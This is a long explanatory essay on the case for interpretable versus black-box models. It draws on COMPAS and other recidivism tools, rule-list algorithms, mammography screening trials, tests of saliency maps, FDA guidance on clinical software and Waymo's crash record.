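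To find out how COMPAS scores depend on age, the three researchers looked at the lowest score at each age. The people with these scores mostly had no criminal record, so little besides age should have affected their scores. The lowest scores fell by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that, whereas the company's published formula implies a constant rate. When the researchers subtracted this age curve from everyone's score, they no longer found clear evidence that COMPAS depended on race.

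Their reconstruction also rests on assumptions that only the company can check, and the company disputed it. In a reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and her colleagues quote the complaint that they were wrong to take the published formula literally, and ask whether the real formula first transforms age in some undisclosed way. So even specialists who had the documentation could not establish how COMPAS uses a defendant's age.

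The objection does not invalidate ProPublica's count of errors, since anyone can count errors from the scores and the later arrests without knowing how COMPAS works. But Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was just as unfair by ProPublica's measure. A gap in error rates between racial groups is therefore weak evidence that a model uses race, although the people it wrongly rates as dangerous suffer the same harm whether or not it does.

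### The best possible short list of rules

Courts that buy a secret model presumably believe that an open one would predict less well. To test this, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS. It searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

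This is the same trade-off as for small decision trees, with a penalty per rule instead of per leaf. The difficulty is the number of possible lists. Two hundred candidate rules can form nearly 8 million different lists of three and about 300 billion lists of five. CORELS builds lists from the top down and uses three kinds of bound to discard most of them unseen. Suppose that it is learning from 1,000 people, with λ at 0.01:

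- A rule that applies to only five people can correct at most 0.5% of the cases but costs 1%, so CORELS ignores every list that contains it.
- The first rule that fits a person decides that person's prediction, so rules added lower down can never undo a mistake made higher up. If the best list so far has three rules and 330 mistakes, its total is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A partial list with two rules and 350 mistakes is already at 0.37. CORELS discards it, along with every longer list that begins the same way.
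- Two partial lists may contain the same rules in a different order and cover the same people. They leave the same people for later rules to deal with, so CORELS keeps only the one with fewer mistakes.

Once the program has examined or discarded every list, it has proved that no other list built from those candidate rules has a lower total. It usually finds the best list within seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes. For the Broward County data, the published result is:

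1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues report that such lists are about as accurate on these data as COMPAS and random forests. Rudin adds that false positives and false negatives are also about as common as with COMPAS. The proof of optimality covers only the training data and lists of this form, so it does not establish these results. The evidence that a court could switch from COMPAS without getting worse predictions comes from comparing the two on people whose records were not used to build the lists.

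Anyone who reads this list can find its faults. It predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man who has never been in trouble, then changes its prediction on his 21st birthday, which a defense lawyer could quickly point out. Readers can also see that the list uses sex only for people aged 18 to 20, whereas the Loomis court could not determine how COMPAS uses it. A judge can see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current crime and can allow for that separately. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

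### Untrained people and a model with two inputs

For a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College recruited people online and showed them short descriptions of Broward County defendants, with each one's sex, age and criminal history (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018). The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and according to Chicago Booth, they were right 62% of the time on average. Dressel and Farid also fitted one logistic regression to the seven facts that the participants had seen and another to just two, age and the number of previous convictions. The two-input model did about as well as COMPAS.

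The result for people depends on the conditions. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a team led by Zhiyuan Lin at Stanford repeated the experiment and got similar figures.

| Predictor | Accuracy, Dressel and Farid | Accuracy, Lin's team |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 62% | 64% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% | 65% |
| Logistic regression | 66.6% | 68% |

In both experiments, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that judges almost never get. Without it, accuracy in the repeat experiment fell to 62%. Algorithms also beat people on three other sets of data. Scientific American reports that the earlier study's researchers contested the new conclusions. The dispute is about whether a court should use a formula at all, and it doesn't affect the finding that a very simple formula can match COMPAS. A 2014 study, cited in Justice Abrahamson's opinion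 in Loomis, had already found that four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

### Why a simple model was likely to exist

Semenova, Rudin and others have tried to explain why such results are so common. Their argument starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. For a family of models F, it contains

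every model f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

where L is the average error on the data and ε is the amount of extra error that the user will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 32% of the time and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in the family that is wrong at most 33% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole family that belongs to the set.

If a large share of the models in a family are good, some of the good ones are probably simple. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) give an example in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Suppose a family has 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple ones are scattered at random, the chance that all of them are bad is about 0.99^526, or half a percent. If 5% of the models are good, 104 simple ones are enough to make the chance that low.

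Simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the example artificial. A further theorem assumes, instead of random scattering, that every good complex model has a simple one close to it and that models close together have similar errors. Under that condition, the more widely the good models spread out, the more good simple ones there must be. But the condition includes much of what a skeptic would want proved. Mathematicians have established something like it for some families; for instance, step functions with enough steps can approximate smooth curves. The three researchers concede that for most methods and datasets nobody can easily check whether the condition holds.

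They therefore also suggest a practical test, running several very different algorithms on the same data. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. Predictions of reoffending pass this test easily. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of the field, found that logistic regression performs similarly to more complex methods such as random forests.

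### How noise produces many good models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he happens to find a job.

1. Noise makes a model's measured error less certain. If a model is wrong with probability e, the variance of its error on one case is e(1 − e). Take a model that is wrong 10% of the time, which gives a variance of 0.09. If chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong 26% of the time and the variance is 0.19. On 1,000 cases, the typical sampling error in its score rises from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.
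2. An algorithm that picks the model with the best training score is then more likely to pick one that was lucky, and it does worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when checking the model on held-out data and switches to a simpler family, such as shallower decision trees.
4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models is good. As trees get deeper, the number of bad ones grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones.

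The team proved the first step for several kinds of noise. For the second, it proved an upper limit, which rises with the variance, on how much worse a model can perform on new cases than on its training data. The third step describes what sensible analysts do, and when the team added noise to four real datasets, the standard checking procedure did select shallower trees. The team proved the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets.

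The third step, in which the simple model catches up with the complex one, depends on how much data there is. The limit in the second step shrinks as the number of cases grows, so an analyst with ten million records has less reason to simplify than one with a few thousand, even if the outcomes are just as noisy. A simpler model may also still be hard to read. A decision tree eight levels deep is simpler than one with twenty levels, but few judges could follow it. The theory gives a reason to look for a readable model, but someone still has to find and test one. Programs can now do more of that work by listing every good small decision tree for a dataset. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a new method for doing this and includes the COMPAS data in its tests.

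When the Rashomon set is large, models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals, so a defendant may be high risk under one model and low risk under another. The state cannot use accuracy to choose between them. If the model is secret, nobody outside the company knows that there was a choice.

### Images and text

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits this argument to problems where two people with identical records can have different outcomes. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, so a model can in principle get every picture right. In such cases, noise gives the analyst no reason to prefer a simpler family of models, and there may be far fewer good models to choose from. Rudin puts computer vision and language in this group and accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate them.

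We therefore can't infer from results in courts and banks whether a readable model of images exists. One may still be possible, and the bird-recognition network that compares parts of pictures is a partial example. Rudin also claims that neural networks cannot make noticeable progress on noisy problems. Her theory supports only the weaker claim that simple models are likely to do about as well, and newer networks such as TabPFN have since done better on tabular data than the ones she had in mind.

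### What a readable rule would not fix

If Northpointe had published its formula, Loomis could have contested the weights and Rodríguez could have shown how the error on his form affected his score, without any advance in computer science. CORELS strengthens the case for disclosure, because if a free list of three rules predicts as well as COMPAS, the state need not accept secrecy in return for accuracy. Companies usually defend secrecy by saying they will not pay for research if competitors can copy the result, and Rudin, Wang and Coker grant that COMPAS took years of painstaking work. Even if COMPAS were published, defendants would still have to check a form of 137 questions for mistakes.

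A model that is only as accurate as COMPAS also makes a wrong prediction for one defendant in three. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that in Dressel and Farid's study, both COMPAS and the untrained people wrongly predicted reoffending for close to 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, and for under 30% of the white ones. A short rule list with similar error rates would make many of the same mistakes, though the public could see the rules behind them. Angelino and colleagues warn against using their lists to make policy, because the lists do not account for how harmful each kind of mistake is and do not show what causes crime.

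Even these error rates are uncertain, because the data record arrests and convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* raises this objection to all such research. Suppose that two people use drugs equally often, but the police patrol only one of their neighborhoods and arrest only the person who lives there. A model that rated that person high risk and the other low risk would be scored as correct on both. As with the pneumonia patients, the test data share the training data's fault, so a good test result cannot reveal it. Reading the model's rules helps a little, since anyone can see that prior offenses count heavily and ask how the police came to record them.

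The most serious problem may be how the state uses the scores. Risk tools are still widely used. New York uses COMPAS in parole decisions, and the law professor Martha Rayner has complained that the parole board's version is secret (Fordham Law News, *Times Union*, 2023). Massachusetts has used another tool, the LS/CMI, which the privacy group EPIC (2022) called unfair and opaque. In New York, a low score does not help prisoners much. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined a non-representative sample of 168 hearings in which the board refused parole. In 85% of them, the prisoner had a low risk score for violence and arrest.

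Since August 2024, Louisiana prisoners have needed a low risk score from a tool called TIGER to be considered for parole. Experts told ProPublica in 2025 that no other state uses risk scores this way. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high scores. Most of the inputs are facts about the past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and nothing a prisoner does in prison affects the score. One of TIGER's creators said its purpose was to decide who needed counseling or training.

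Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, had completed the classes the parole board asked him to take. The state canceled his hearing two months beforehand because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He told reporters that prisoners have no idea how the scores work. If the state showed him the formula, he could check it for mistakes, but if there were none, he would still have no hearing. In 2021 Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar record, was able to tell the board that the score was wrong about him. The board released him, and almost four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

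## Reading medical images: evidence from outcomes and evidence from explanations

A court could replace COMPAS with three rules, but researchers may not find an equally simple substitute for the neural networks that read medical images. Holm cited programs that help radiologists find cancers as an example of black boxes worth accepting for their results. Researchers in Sweden have now measured those results in a large randomized trial.

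### The MASAI trial

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram (a breast X-ray), which two radiologists normally read. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over some of the reading without more cancers being missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women took part (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The trial randomly assigned each woman's scan to standard double reading or reading with AI support.

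The software, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, a type that looks for local patterns across an image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describe how the trial used it:

1. The network gave each scan a risk score.
2. Scans with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and scans with a high score went to two.
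3. The software marked suspicious spots on the image for the radiologists to look at.

A radiologist therefore read every scan, but the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a woman's screening found nothing and before her next screening, or within two years of her last one. They include the cancers that the readers missed. The detection rates in this table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes.

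| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found. The first two rows give 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not call back.

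MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The team decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is just under the limit of 1.20, the AI-supported method passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Chance could easily produce the difference between the counts, 82 with AI support and 93 without, although Lund University's announcement has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the fall was not significant and endorses AI-supported reading anyway. The endorsement is reasonable because sensitivity rose significantly and radiologists did much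 less work.

The extra cancers found are harder to interpret. With about 53,000 women in each group, 1.4 more per thousand is roughly 74 women, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 74 cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. Explaining why the network marked a spot would not help, because it would not show how fast that cancer would have grown.

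### What the trial shows about an unexplained model

None of this evidence required anyone to understand how Transpara calculates its scores. The team counted the cancers that screening missed, which is possible because a missed cancer, unlike a wrongly refused loan, is usually discovered eventually. The decision to adopt this software in Swedish screening relied mostly on a record of results, though people often expect such decisions to need an explanation of how the software works.

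The trial tested software and radiologists together, so it is not evidence that the network could safely read scans alone. It also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. Although the marks don't explain the network's reasoning, they help a radiologist because she can look at the marked area and judge for herself.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarizes two other studies that tested different arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04), and AI alone was also non-inferior (0.98). But a conference of radiologists still discussed the scans that the AI flagged. In the Korean study AI-STREAM, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review also calculates a combined result for these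 two studies and MASAI, but advises against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions. The same caution applies to citing MASAI as support for "AI in radiology" in general.

A trial's result also depends on the people and machines involved. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but they could not test future scanners. Radiologists' skills may also change. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Something else may have caused the fall, since the study only compared results before and after. If radiologists lose skill in the same way, their readings in the MASAI arrangement could slowly get worse.

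### X-ray models that learn the hospital

Large tests can mislead when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and others in which a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on marks specific to each hospital's images instead of signs of the disease.

An invented example shows how well such a model can score. Suppose researchers pool 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. At the first, which treats very sick people, 40% of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second, 5% do. A network learns to recognize only which hospital took the X-ray, and rates every patient at the first hospital as high risk. The first hospital accounts for 400 of the 450 patients with pneumonia and 600 of the 1,550 without it, so the network's AUC is about 0.75 even though it does not detect any signs of pneumonia.

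Testing the network on held-back X-rays wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same two hospitals supplied them. The researchers could find it by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital, which would be 0.5 at both. They could also test the network at a third hospital, or cover the lungs in each picture and see whether the predictions stay the same. None of these checks requires an interpretable model, but somebody has to suspect the shortcut or have access to images from elsewhere. Hospitals sometimes use models without enough testing of this kind. Sánchez cites a program for detecting sepsis that hospitals were already using when an independent test found an AUC of only 0.63.

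A test at a new hospital would miss some shortcuts. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gives the example of heart failure in women. If doctors tend to miss it, a model trained on their diagnoses may wrongly learn that being female lowers the risk. If doctors elsewhere miss it too, the model's error will match their records, just as the asthma rule could have matched records from other hospitals. To find such a shortcut, someone has to get more accurate diagnoses or see what information the model is using.

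### How a saliency map works

Saliency maps are the usual attempt to see what an image model is using. The simplest kind comes from one calculation:

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

Here x is the image, S is the network's score for a diagnosis and E is the map. Each pixel's value in the map is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the value for that pixel is 0.2. A computer can calculate every pixel's value in one backward pass through the network. It then colors the pixels with the largest values, which often look like a glowing patch on the X-ray.

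The map describes small changes only. If the network is already almost certain, no small change to any pixel will affect the score much, so the map may be nearly blank even where the disease is obvious. Researchers have therefore invented many variants:

- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so that it includes points where the network was still undecided.
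- SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image.
- Grad-CAM uses the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position, which produces a blurry patch instead of single pixels.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive outlines.

### Testing the maps

A saliency map's sharp, persuasive outline of a tumor might come from the image and have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests for this. In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. Such a network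 can memorize the training labels but learns no real relationship between the images and their labels, so its maps should look quite different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Result with random weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes, as it should |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The positive and negative values are scrambled, but the object's outline remains visible |
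| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, although people sometimes cite the paper as if all saliency maps had failed. The middle row is arguably the most troubling result, because a person who looked at those maps would see a bird in the right place and conclude that the network was working. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which finds outlines without using any network, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. In their medical example, an explanation that stays the same after someone randomly assigns diagnoses to CT scans explains nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

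*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the pictures used. When a photograph contains a single object, a map has little else to highlight, whether the network is trained or not. The paper instead used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient then both passed the random-weights test, because they highlighted the object that determined the answer. This is a good reason not to reject guided backpropagation on the first test alone, but it doesn't help a hospital much, because a method whose results vary with the kind of picture has to be tested again on X-rays.

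Passing the test only shows that a map depends on what the network learned. According to the paper itself, nobody knows what the correct map is. Even a perfect map would show only which parts of the image the network is sensitive to, not how it uses them, as in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute.

### Do image explanations help doctors notice a bad model?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant saw descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

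All the clinicians began with two cases without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI advice, three with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a model that the team had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a saliency map laid over the X-ray.

| Advice | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
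|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased advice did far more harm than the accurate advice did good. The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps might recover more than half of the loss or make it slightly worse. Even with heatmaps, clinicians who received biased advice did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

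Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician would have had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, then work out without further help from it that the model was estimating the patient's age and that its advice was therefore worthless for this patient. Reading a term for age in an additive model would have been much easier.

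These clinicians answered a survey about written cases, and a doctor at the bedside may be more careful or more rushed. The Hospitalist adds that the cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison with baseline. Neither is likely to explain an eleven-point fall, because the same clinicians improved when the advice was accurate.

Other experiments also find that showing a heatmap helps little more than showing the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 16%, as having a low risk of bias.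 Some of the eight measured opinions. In one, 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted Grad-CAM maps. In another, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual explanations in the form of altered images. People may well prefer an explanation that does not improve their accuracy, and it could even make them less accurate if it leads them to trust a biased model more.

Training does not reliably solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an older model and the task involved no images, but the trial shows that a human check can lower accuracy as well as protect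 it.

An explanation may work better if the reader can compare it directly with the evidence. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tested this by recording where people looked on X-rays that might show fluid around the lung. The AI's recommendation was right in 18 trials and wrong in six. As the title states, explanations that people could verify helped them check the image. But each X-ray always came with the same recommendation, so the effect of wrong advice is hard to separate from the effect of a difficult image. Readers can also see fluid around the lung, whereas a heatmap on a bone gives them nothing comparable to check, because the bone is there and the error lies in what the model infers from it.

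Conditions in such experiments are often far from those in a hospital. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers and students read images on their own devices and could not return to earlier ones. Their accuracy was lower than the researchers expected. MASAI measured what happened to patients over two years, and none of these studies of explanations is comparable.

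### The American rule about reviewing the basis

American law gives explanations a specific job in medicine. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has not counted as a medical device, so it escapes the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's current interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

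1. It does not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who still makes the decision.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

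Software that reads medical images fails the first criterion, so a mammography program remains a device however well it explains its results. The FDA gives the example of software that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary, with a recommended diagnosis, for her to revise. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against this software, but the rules apply if the software reads the image to produce the findings.

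A developer could probably meet most of the FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion with a black box, although the criterion sounds like a requirement for an interpretable model. This is because much of the "basis" is evidence about how well the software performs. The FDA recommends a plain-language summary of the general approach, which may be machine learning, along with a description of the data and the results of validation studies. The software should also tell the doctor which relevant facts about the patient are missing. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software". The guidance adds, however, that doctors will find it easier to understand the software's recommendation if they can see how it applied its logic to the patient.

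The law therefore lets a doctor's review partly replace the FDA's. If she can examine the basis for the software's advice, the FDA need not examine the software. The experiments cast doubt on this arrangement. Jabbour's clinicians had the patient's history, the laboratory results and the X-ray itself, and could have reached their own diagnosis, but biased advice still swayed them. The experiment doesn't test the rule directly, because it used image software, which the rule excludes, and gave clinicians heatmaps rather than a summary of validation studies. A doctor who had read that a model had never been tested on people over 80 might have been more careful with it.

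The FDA calls this danger automation bias, meaning that people rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. It says the bias gets worse when there is little time, so software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion. For example, a program that estimates the long-term risk of heart disease from a few facts may avoid the device rules, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours may not. Jabbour's results suggest that the bias can be strong even when nobody's life depends on a quick answer.

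The FDA may put less weight on explanations for newer products. In August, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA's proposed framework bases risk on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports both measures. Neither covers whether anyone can explain an output, though that could affect how independently a doctor lets the device act.

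### Medicine already uses treatments it cannot explain

Medicine's history is a strong argument for accepting a well-tested black-box model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilizes mood. Some treatments with persuasive explanations, on the other hand, did great harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they thought removing more tissue would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. When causes are this poorly understood, a trial is often a better guide than a plausible theory.

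On this view, regulators should require proof that a model is accurate at a particular task and allow its use only for that task. Favoring readable models even when they are less accurate would leave some cancers undetected. The asthma rule then looks like the result of using a model for a question its data could not answer, which careful limits on use could have prevented. As Holm pointed out, experts cannot fully explain their own judgment either, and the reasons a doctor gives afterwards may not be the real ones.

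Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, take the opposite position. They argue that physicians are unlikely to rely on models that cannot justify their outputs. Lund University's report that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening counts against this. Their stronger arguments, that a black box may hide a false pattern and that post-hoc explanations can mislead, are familiar from Caruana and Rudin.

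The comparison with drugs is also weakened by the fact that an aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, while a network's input changes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner. This is a difference of degree, since patients also vary in how they respond to drugs. It matters most for the hospital shortcut, where a model could pass a good trial at two hospitals and fail at the third. A developer can also release several new versions of its software during a trial as long as MASAI, which took almost five years from its first participant to its final results. The argument from aspirin therefore supports a black box only in the version and conditions that a trial has covered, and only if missed cancers are still counted afterwards. Mammography can meet these requirements because screening programs already record missed cancers.

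### Image models that compare cases

Bektaş and Gönen recommend, among other designs, networks that reason from prototypes, like the one that identified birds by comparing parts of photographs. Applied to a mammogram, such a network would work roughly as follows:

1. It converts each small region of the scan into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
2. It compares every region with stored examples from earlier patients, such as the spiky edge of a known cancer and the smooth edge of a harmless cyst.
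3. It keeps the closest match for each stored example.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, where s_j is the scan's similarity to example j and w_j is that example's weight:

score = Σ w_j s_j(x)

Suppose the spiky edge has a weight of 2 and the smooth edge a weight of −1.5. A scan with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them gets 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 points toward cancer. The program can show the radiologist the matching regions side by side, and she might object that this "spiky edge" is only a fold of skin. This objection is more useful than any she could make to a heatmap, because the display shows which feature the network matched to the region. The explanation is also faithful as far as it goes, since the network does compute its score from this sum.

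But the first step is still a deep network, and nobody can follow how it decides that two regions are alike. It might match them partly because they came from the same scanner. A prototype network is therefore interpretable only in its last few steps, and researchers would still have to test it for hospital shortcuts. Bektaş and Gönen suggest using real patients as the stored examples so that a doctor can look up their records. She could then at least check whether all the matches for one diagnosis came from the same clinic.

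They describe prototype methods in medical imaging as explored, which is much weaker evidence than a trial with 105,934 women. They also grant that black boxes are often highly accurate and that the simplest readable models may not be accurate enough for complex data. To replace Transpara, a prototype network would have to help radiologists find as many cancers, and it should also do better than heatmaps in an experiment like Jabbour's. If clinicians follow a biased prototype network as readily as they followed the biased models with heatmaps, its readable last steps will help the engineers who test it more than the doctors who rely on it.

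## Driverless cars: safety shown by crash rates

A radiologist looks at every scan that Transpara scores, but nobody reviews a driverless car's decisions before it acts on them. The car's software repeatedly detects what is around it, predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do, and chooses a path. A wrong choice can kill someone. Holm expected such cars to be worth accepting for their results, and there are now enough results to check this. As in the MASAI trial, researchers can judge the system by counting bad outcomes, because serious crashes are hard to miss.

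### Waymo's record

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | 95% confidence interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
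|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on a graph. The intervals in the table come from applying Waymo's method, an exact Poisson calculation, to the counts implied by its figures.

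Waymo had three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true rate could be several times higher or lower than 0.01, but even the top of the interval is less than a sixth of the human rate. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would get that result by chance about 15% of the time.

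Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury-causing crashes at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 types, although for rare types only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

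### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo has to report even minor contact, while human drivers often report nothing, so a comparison of raw crash counts would be unfair to Waymo. Its researchers construct the benchmark in four steps:

1. They take police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, without freeways.
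2. They count the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's rate counts its own cars, so the human rate has to count cars too.
3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.
4. For crashes with any injury, they add the 32% that people are estimated not to report to the police.

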